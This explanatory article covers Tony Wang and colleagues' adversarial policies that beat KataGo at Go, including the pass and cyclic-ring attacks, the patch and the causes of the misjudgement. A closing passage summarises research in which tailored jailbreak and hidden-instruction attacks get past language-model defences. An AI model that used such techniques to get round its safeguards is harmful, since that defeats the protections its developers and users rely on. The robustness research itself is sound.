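# Tony Wang on adversarial policies that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo

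## What was the interview about, and what does a reader need to know first?

In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, a PhD student in computer science at MIT, and ten co-authors trained programs to play the board game Go against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their programs play Go badly enough that human amateurs beat them easily, but the best one wins nearly all its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) call such a program an adversarial policy, meaning a player trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses, using only legal moves. They call the opponent the victim, and its way of playing stays fixed. The result bears on whether machine learning systems that perform far above human level in ordinary use also perform well against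 the opponents that are worst for them.

### The interview

Wang discussed the work on *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's podcast about AI and its risks. According to an episode list, the conversation is from 4 August 2023 and lasts three minutes, while other interviews from those weeks ran between 12 and 24. Trazzi introduces Wang in the podcast's feed as an MIT student whose paper the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had accepted as an oral presentation. A second part, *Kellin Pelrine on beating the strongest go AI*, followed on 4 October 2023 and runs about 18 minutes. Its description labels Wang's video "Part 1 (about the paper)". Pelrine is the team's Go expert and learned to carry out the attack by hand. Trazzi's episode descriptions link to transcripts for several other guests but not for Wang or Pelrine, so Wang's reasoning is recorded mainly in the paper and in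 what he and his colleagues wrote afterwards.

Tony Wang works on adversarial robustness and is advised by Nir Shavit at MIT, according to FAR AI's profile *Tony Wang*. He worked on the Go project with Adam Gleave and others at FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Wang and Gleave share first authorship of the paper. According to its statement of contributions, Wang invented and implemented A-MCTS-S, the search method the adversary uses to look ahead while accounting for its victim's replies, and he ran and analysed many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper.

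### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is. Players call a group dead when its owner can no longer save it, even if it still has liberties.

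The aim of Go is to control more of the board than the opponent. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Wang and colleagues scored their games under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal ruleset for computer Go. Each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection that only their stones surround. An empty region that borders stones of both colours scores for neither player. White also gets 6.5 points, called komi, as compensation for moving second.

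That last provision makes computer Go different from the game people usually play. When two humans finish, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such step, so a few hopeless enemy stones inside a large territory can keep its owner from scoring the points, unless the owner captures them before the game ends. The team's version, however, removes enemy stones, but only from areas held by "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent could not capture even by making any number of moves in a row. KataGo trained on many rulesets, with the current rules given to the network as an input, and this ruleset made up a larger share of the training data than any other.

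### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and volunteers now donate much of the computing power for its training. KataGo is built around a neural network with two main outputs, called heads. The policy head assigns each legal move a probability of being the right one. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play using the policy head alone, which Go programmers call playing without search.

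Normally it searches first, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each trip down the tree starts from the position on the board. Wherever it is KataGo's turn, the trip follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined so far after move c, and P(c) is the probability that the policy head gives to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current point in the tree onwards, n(c) is the number of those that lie beyond c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side and selects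 the move that looks worst for KataGo. When a trip reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position and the search adds it to the tree. After a set number of trips, KataGo plays one of the moves it has explored most, usually the most explored.

The number of positions the search examines before each move is called the number of visits, and raising it makes the program stronger. The formula also shows how much the search depends on the network. The search rarely explores moves to which the policy head gives a low probability, and if the value head is wrong about a type of position, the search will be wrong too until it reads far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

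KataGo learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero did. After the games, it trains its policy head to predict the moves its search chose and its value head to predict who won. Search finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating the search improves the network, and a better network improves the search. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, which they call Latest, had trained on about 57 million of these games. They estimate that its training took at least 15,881 V100 GPU days, or more than 43 years of computation on a single Nvidia V100 chip.

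### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games for every one lost. No direct measurement against humans existed for this network, so they built a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. From this they assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which placed it some 400 points above the top human rating of 3,845. The strongest network from the original KataGo paper was slightly better than ELF OpenGo at equal search. Latest, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against that older network at 1,600 visits. Adding up the gaps gave these figures:

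| KataGo's search per move | Estimated Elo | Comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,740 | weak professional |
| 8 visits | about 3,060 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 visits | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the top player |

Wang and his colleagues set the threshold for superhuman play at around 128 visits. At 4,096 visits, the setting used for their main result, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. They also used rankings on the online Go server KGS to estimate KataGo's strength without search, and placed it at about the level of a top-100 European player. In one passage of the paper they call the no-search version competitive with top professionals, but their detailed estimates support the lower figure.

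This chain of comparisons has two weaknesses. With 20 wins and no losses, we can be 95% confident only that the win rate is above about 83%. The comparisons also assume that ratings add up, so that if A is well ahead of B and B is well ahead of C, A will beat C by an even wider margin. The team's adversaries break this assumption because they beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. The Elo figures are therefore a guide to how KataGo does against players who are trying to play good Go.

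On that measure, KataGo's lead is still large. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, valued that head start at about 18 points. He said that professionals who take the same handicap against another program, FineArt, lose around nine games in ten. He also said that the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games, and that the weakness Wang's team found played no part in Shin's wins. Morse would be surprised if a perfect player could gain more than about one stone, or 14 points, on KataGo over a whole game.

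### Why Go looked like a hard target

Ratings of this kind describe average-case performance, meaning results against typical opponents. Worst-case robustness is how well a system does against whichever opponent is worst for it. In games, this can be measured exactly as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible counter-strategy wins against a player than it could win against perfect play. Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent that wins reliably gives a lower bound on it, and training an adversarial policy is a way to find such an opponent.

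There were decent reasons to expect KataGo to have few exploitable weaknesses. Self-play is already adversarial, because KataGo always trains against a copy of itself, and a weakness that the copy can exploit loses games and so tends to disappear. In an idealised form, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, and it can cycle between strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles fade in real games like Go as the players get stronger.

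Earlier evidence pointed the other way, but it came from much weaker systems. In 2020, Gleave and others trained adversarial policies against simulated robots that performed well below human level. In those environments, an attacker can often win just by making the victim move slightly differently. It was therefore unclear whether the problem was self-play itself or victims that were not very good yet. KataGo was a harder test because it was far enough above human level to absorb some mistakes. It had also been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

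Wang's team assumed that KataGo had some flaws, since no computer can play perfect Go. They wanted to know whether an attacker could find a decisive flaw without simply building a better Go program. So they tracked how much computing the adversary used along with its win rate, and they looked for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Wang, a Go novice, supplied part of the evidence by convincingly beating the team's strongest adversary, a win recorded on the project's *Human games* page.

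### How the claim grew

The paper's title and headline win rate changed over time. It first appeared in November 2022, and a NeurIPS workshop accepted it under a more modest title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). At that stage, the adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. It won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search, which justified "professional-level" in the title, and more than 50% when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman.

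A revision in January 2023 added "superhuman" to the title and raised the second figure to more than 77% against KataGo at superhuman settings. The final version, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) published in the ICML proceedings that July, a few weeks before the interview, reports more than 97%. Both the attack and the test conditions changed between versions, so the percentages don't show one attack steadily improving. The team blocked the early-ending trick by hand and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary found a different exploit, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones and works at search levels where the first one fails.

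## How do the adversarial policies beat KataGo?

Wang's team built its adversaries from KataGo's own training code. The team kept most of KataGo's training method but changed the opponent, so that each adversary trains to beat KataGo.

### The threat model

An adversary plays one side of an ordinary game and can only place stones or pass. Its one advantage over a normal opponent is gray-box access to the victim, which means it can run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output, but cannot see the weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone who runs their own copy of a Go program has at least this much access, and because KataGo is open source, they could read its weights too. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn from the games.

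Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with another attack from 2022, in which Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues got KataGo to play badly at under 50 visits by adding two specially chosen moves to the board. Wang's team points out that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. In their own setup, KataGo chooses all of its own moves.

### Training against a frozen opponent

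The adversary learns from victim-play instead of self-play, which KataGo used. In victim-play, it plays all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trains only on positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. The threat model rules out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes training more likely to find a weakness instead of producing another strong Go player. But a random network loses almost every game against a good opponent, so it learns very little at first from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training code also trains the network to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board, which the adversary can learn even from games it loses. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in Latest,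 and needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

Like KataGo, the adversary searches before it moves, but ordinary tree search would work badly for it. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would predict KataGo's replies as if KataGo played like the adversary. The team therefore developed a modified search called adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. On the adversary's turns, the search picks moves by nearly the same formula as KataGo's. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network and draws a reply from the probabilities in the policy head. If KataGo's network usually leaves a certain threat unanswered, the threat will usually succeed in the search, and the adversary will play it even though a beginner would see the answer.

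The variants of A-MCTS differ in how faithfully they predict the victim:

- **A-MCTS-S**, the sample variant, draws the victim's replies straight from its policy head. This is a good model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches.
- **A-MCTS-R**, the recursive variant, runs a complete search on the victim's behalf each time the victim is to move. That makes the prediction as accurate as it can be, but it multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits. For an adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096, that comes to about 2.5 million network evaluations per move.

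The team trained with the cheap sample variant and used the recursive one mainly to measure what the cheap one misses.

Training also follows a curriculum. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training (checkpoints), so the adversary can start against an early, weak version and move to a stronger one when it wins often enough. The curriculum for the main attack had 28 stages. In the first 11, the victim progressed from a very early checkpoint to Latest, always without search. In the other 17, the victim was always Latest, and its search gradually increased from 2 visits to 131,072. To advance, the adversary had to win more than half its games in the early stages and more than 75% once the victim was searching.

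### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against Latest playing without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes an adversary that claims one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it.

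Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't. After KataGo's last stone, its value head always estimated the chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted an average win of about 134 points when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions correctly, and the team guesses that KataGo's network fails because self-play included nothing like them.

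Many Go players thought this was cheating. In a LessWrong discussion of the first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, several argued that KataGo had really won, since human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead. One of them called the result an artefact of the scoring system, but withdrew the claim after checking the definition of a pass-alive group. Wang accepted in a comment that the adversary won on a technicality, but wrote that "it was a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of." KataGo's training rules would also have scored these games as losses for KataGo, and Wang's team had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early to please human opponents.

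A better objection is that the attack hardly matters in practice, because a little search stops it. Against Latest with 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games with the sample variant of A-MCTS. The recursive variant won 88%, but this fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack failed from 32 visits on. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said that KataGo's creator, David Wu, could reproduce the bad passes in the network alone but not once KataGo searched even slightly. After the workshop version, Wang and colleagues redid their tests with settings closer to real match play, and the final paper no longer claims that the pass attack beats a nearly superhuman KataGo. The error in KataGo's network is real, but it affects almost nobody who uses the program normally.

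### The patch

To stop the trick, the team changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The pass attack then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch barely affected KataGo's ordinary play. The patched version won 46% of its games against the unpatched one, both without search and when each used 2,048 visits.

The patch introduced a weakness of its own. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move there anyway. The team trained one adversary starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. It learned to beat the patched program by setting up these standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched one. So whenever the team found an attack that worked against the patched program, they had to test it on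 the original as well.

### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. For a while, it seemed to be making no progress. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the project, a team member recalled that they considered cancelling the run and kept it going only because they had idle GPUs. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

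Games saved during training show how the strategy developed. At first the adversary won by capturing groups that KataGo had misjudged, in no pattern a human could make out. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. This worked when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps, most of the large groups were rings. The adversary started to beat a searching KataGo consistently only near 500 million steps, and by then it was setting traps that took more moves to close.

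Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, goes through a typical game in *Game analysis*. KataGo plays black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays white. The adversary opens so poorly that by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would be well ahead. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group that would normally look dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore moves there.

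From move 74, the adversary uses its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones have begun to surround them, and over the next hundred or so moves KataGo's stones join into a single closed ring. Meanwhile the adversary builds a second wall around the outside, so the ring has white stones both inside and outside it. KataGo can still save the ring easily, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the move. At move 189, its last chance, KataGo plays somewhere else. After that the ring cannot escape, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

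### How often it works

The final version of this adversary, using 600 visits per move, had these results against Latest, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Unpatched | no search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
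| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The results against the unpatched program show that the attack does not depend on the patch. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so they are much less precise. The adversary very probably wins more than half its games at both settings, but these games alone can't show whether it does worse at ten million visits than at one million. The team also had to run the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time, and more threads tend to make KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits.

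Training this adversary took far more compute than training the first. It used 2,223 V100 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though it played less than 2% as many games as KataGo. Most of that compute went to running the victim, because KataGo had to search during the training games. The later stages of training brought diminishing returns. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

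### Why more search doesn't save KataGo

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. To find out how much search it needs in practice to detect the trap, Pelrine tested it on ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits. Each position was its last chance to win. It chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000, so more search does help, at amounts that people can actually run.

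But the adversary had also trained against more search and adapted to it. Pelrine compared 25 wins by an earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final version at ten million. He counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of the ring. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). With a longer delay, KataGo has to search further ahead to reach the capture, and until then it relies on a value head that rates the ring as safe. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million, it chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search alone is not a realistic fix.

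More search doesn't help the adversary much. It does best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may hurt. A better model of the victim is more useful. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position but then let the ring escape, because the sample variant had predicted that KataGo would not defend. When the team replayed the five positions with the recursive variant, the adversary found the right move in all of them. This took only 10 simulated visits for the victim in two of the positions and 100,000 in the hardest. The method could therefore probably beat a KataGo with a lot of search more often than the published win rates show.

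### What goes wrong inside KataGo

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, though sometimes it swings back and forth first. In a second game from *Game analysis*, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It swung like this again before the adversary captured the group at move 273. The adversary's estimates of the same games change slowly and are less confident.

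Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a break in it. In some pairs, they changed the colour of a single stone, chosen so that the change made almost no difference to the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. The team then looked at the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. Each layer has 256 channels of activations, and each channel is a grid the size of the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed sharply across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. Moving a stone had no such effect on those channels when the ring was already broken in both positions.

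The same channels stood out when the team compared Latest with a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. But some differences between the two networks begin earlier, around layers 16 to 22, so the team cautions that layer 26 may only be where the error shows most clearly. The comparison also shows only a correlation. To show that these channels cause the mistake, someone would have to change their values and see whether KataGo's evaluation improved, which the team leaves as a possible next step.

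In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong post, Wu proposed an explanation of what KataGo's network is computing. The network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which he compared to a game of telephone. To count a group's liberties, each stone could add its own to the number arriving from one side and pass the total along. This gives the right answer on a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the messages can keep circulating, so that the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A doomed ring would then look very safe. A method that also worked for rings would take up more of the network, and Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training does little to favour such a method. He put his confidence in the general idea at over 70%.

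The strongest evidence for the first part of this account is that the misjudgement goes away when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. This makes the loop itself the likely trigger, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice or that convolution is to blame. The team tried convolutional networks whose layers each covered a larger area, and the problem did not improve, though they had trained those networks on old KataGo games and considered the test inconclusive. They later trained a Go program with a different architecture, a transformer, and the original cyclic attack worked on that too, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's site.

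Wu has since described the cause less definitely, saying in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that people are not entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake. He still points to the rarity of rings in the training data, but his example is now about eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by checking who controls the four points diagonal to it, but this rule can fail when the group forms a loop. A network that had learned the rule would misjudge some rings even if it counted every liberty correctly.

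## What does the result show about robustness, and what does it not show?

KataGo was far above human level on every ordinary measure, yet a program that most amateurs can beat won 97% of its games against it. This one counterexample is enough to show that a system's strength against ordinary opponents doesn't guarantee strength against the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also conclude that AI systems will not become robust just by becoming more capable, so developers will have to work on robustness separately. One program's weakness can't establish that broader claim, which depends on how widely similar weaknesses occur in other Go programs and other kinds of AI.

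### Who beats whom

Wang's team found the loop it was looking for. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, meaning that no ranking from strongest to weakest fits all four, so the adversary can't simply be a better Go player than KataGo.

Wang himself was the amateur who beat the adversaries. *Human games* lists two games in which he beat the cyclic adversary, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and two in which he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points. Four games by one person is a small sample, but the margins are large. The team also ran the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. Other novices beat it there, and it beat other Go programs with the cyclic attack.

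Wang's games were an imperfect test because the adversary had no model of him, so its search modeled him as KataGo playing with a single visit. It may have chosen moves to exploit mistakes that KataGo would make and Wang would not. The team predicts that the adversary would lose even with an accurate model of him, because the attack does not carry over well even between versions of KataGo. For example, the adversary that beats Latest does much worse against a very early checkpoint. Nobody has tested the prediction, but the loop doesn't depend on it, because the same adversary, with the same built-in assumption about its opponent, beats KataGo and loses to Wang.

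### Measuring exploitability

The win rate also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. In symbols, the exploitability of a player π is

max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where σ is any opposing strategy, u(σ, π) is the average payoff to σ when it plays π, and v is the payoff when both sides play perfectly. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Komi of 6.5 points rules out draws. If each side plays Black half the time, neither has an advantage and v is 0. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games then has an average payoff of

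0.973 × (+1) + 0.027 × (−1) = 0.946

The best possible opponent would do at least as well as this adversary, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 on a scale that ends at 1. Allowing for sampling error, the bound lies between about 0.92 and 0.96. At ten million visits, the adversary's 72% win rate gives a bound of 0.44. This drop could mean that more search makes KataGo less exploitable, or only that this adversary is worse at attacking it, and we can't tell which from a lower bound.

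The win rate of 0.946 is remarkable because a player that loses to novices achieved it. A high win rate alone would not be surprising, since a perfect player would presumably win nearly every game against any existing program, and KataGo with 512 visits would do the same against KataGo without search.

### Other Go programs

If only KataGo had this weakness, we could conclude little from the result about superhuman programs in general. The evidence from automated play that other programs share it looks weak. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates provide no information about exploitability, because the lower bounds they give are negative and exploitability is never below zero.

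A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, argued that the attack showed a problem with one AI and not a fact about Go, since it didn't transfer well. Wang replied on the team's behalf that even a 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo was too high for the adversary's general playing strength. A human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3,245, which would put them in the top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the adversary should be at least a top professional, "but our adversary loses to a weak amateur (myself)." The adversary had also won those games with the cyclic attack, even though it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. The commenter withdrew the claim and wrote that the weakness seemed to be "a fact about ~all the top Go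 AIs".

David Wu set up ring positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought the win rates were low mostly because nobody had trained an adversary against those programs, and that one trained to beat them would probably win consistently. Work by Timbers and colleagues, which Wang's team discusses in its paper, gives this some support. They trained a similar attack against a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang's team estimates that the replica with 800 visits was at least as good as a top-200 professional.

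Kellin Pelrine's games show most directly that the weakness is shared. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and then used it with no help from a computer:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot on KGS | standard human conditions | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | the bot starts with nine handicap stones | won |
| KataGo, a newer network | 100,000 visits | won |
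| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available to play on KGS at the time. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A top human player given a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to a human or a machine. The single games the team published were demonstrations, so they don't show how often he would win under those conditions. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program whose network the team couldn't access when it designed the attack.

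A human can succeed where the adversary mostly failed by adapting the idea to each program's style. The adversary had therefore found a general strategy, not just a sequence of moves that confuses one network. But these programs combine self-play, a neural network and tree search in much the same way as AlphaZero, so the tests establish a weakness only in one family of Go programs.

### The attacker's advantages

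The objection about a scoring technicality applies only to the pass attack. In the cyclic attack, KataGo loses stones that would be captured under any ruleset. The objection is also hard to apply to Pelrine's games on KGS, which were played under the conditions people normally play in.

Another objection is that the attack took too much preparation to count as beating KataGo. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that humans were carrying out a strategy found by a KataGo-style training program, which had used up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The commenter compared this to querying a simulator of the chess player Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and said that at some point you would no longer be the one winning. The post's author replied that players have always prepared with computers, coaches and books. Because players can't memorise every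 possible game, the author argued, whatever they learn has to be general enough to apply in new positions, which makes it a strategy. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit.

The objection is reasonable as a point about who deserves the credit, and it shows that the flaw was hard to find. But the search only has to succeed once. After that, Pelrine needed some game records and his own skill, and nobody who copied him had to repeat the training. Someone could likewise develop an attack on an open-source system and use it on a private one.

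The comparison with Carlsen does show a limit of the result. KataGo could not learn from its losses during the attack, whereas a human who kept losing to the same trap would notice. Professionals don't fall for this trap, but we don't know how they would fare against an equally thorough search for their own weaknesses, because no one has been able to run millions of training games against a frozen copy of a human professional. The experiments therefore don't show that humans are more robust than Go programs overall.

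### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Wang's team kept the word "superhuman", but the LessWrong author thought that people should stop applying it to Go programs and should talk about Go more as they talk about StarCraft, a video game in which AI had not clearly overtaken the best players. The post's first title drew complaints because a game is "solved" only when the result of perfect play is known, which is not true of Go. The author changed the title but kept the argument that humans can beat the strongest programs, so those programs are probably not superhuman.

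The dispute over whether KataGo is superhuman is mostly about which opponents it must beat. It qualified in 2023, and still does, if it only has to beat the best humans when they play as well as they can. But Pelrine beat it repeatedly, so it did not qualify in 2023 if it has to beat every human whatever they try.

Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026 tested only the first meaning. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, losing the first and winning the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the last game, with a 99% chance of winning. Such an estimate assumes that both sides play about equally well from then on, but KataGo is the stronger player.

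The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on the second game.

Shin planned to protect his lead. In the second game he chose an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long, complicated sequence that fills much of one corner and leaves less of the board where he could lose points. Wang had mentioned this opening in his LessWrong comment as a known weak spot of older Go programs, which developers had since fixed. Nate Morse's account in his interview with Lantz suggests that Shin used it differently. He had memorised the correct replies, partly by studying KataGo, so he got through the complications without losing ground. In the third game he avoided big fights and gave up only about seven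 points of his lead. These moves would have been good against any strong opponent.

Pelrine beat KataGo more than three years before Shin did, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) is wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat it. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more accurately describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes the handicap. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three, while a strong amateur who knew the trap could give a KataGo-based bot nine stones and win. The gap between these results is not a precise measurement, because the two opponents were not the same program and KataGo had trained on ring positions by the time Shin played it. But it illustrates well how little a rating against ordinary play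 predicts about worst-case performance.

### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues argue that if a target as hard as KataGo has such a flaw, many other systems probably do too. They mention automated trading and self-driving cars as areas where similar failures could do serious harm.

But they also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and there are some reasons to think so. A Go game lasts for hundreds of moves, which gives an adversary time to steer towards a rare position. One misjudged group can decide the game. The opponent can also make any legal move, while someone trying to make a self-driving car fail has less control over what the car encounters. The team suggests attacking strong programs in other games and settings to find out. Its experiments show that a very capable system can have a severe hidden flaw, but without such tests we don't know how common these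 flaws are.

The LessWrong post's author drew a different lesson about concepts. Liberties and living groups are among the first things a Go player learns, and the author had been certain that a program as strong as KataGo would have learned them properly. Instead, it seemed to have learned something that matches the human concept in almost every ordinary game but fails on rings. The author counted this against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wu's hypothesis about liberty counting would explain the mistake, because ordinary games provide almost no evidence to distinguish the correct method from a simpler one that fails on rings. If he is right, good results in ordinary games are weak evidence about what a network has learned.

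KataGo lost these games because it misjudged positions. Its training rewarded it for winning, and nothing in the games suggests that it was pursuing anything else. The result is therefore evidence about whether a system does its job reliably under attack, but not about whether an AI system might have aims that its developers did not intend.

Reporting on Pelrine's wins, the Financial Times said that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. The Go experiments did not test any language models, but later studies have found similar weaknesses in them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Gleave and others from the Go project, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had specific safety training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025)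 tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers have tried to prevent, and against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that attackers almost never succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang and his co-authors worked on a deliberately easier version of the problem, trying only to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and filters on inputs and outputs all failed to prevent this completely. The team's own classifier, which reads the whole conversation, did better but could still be beaten.

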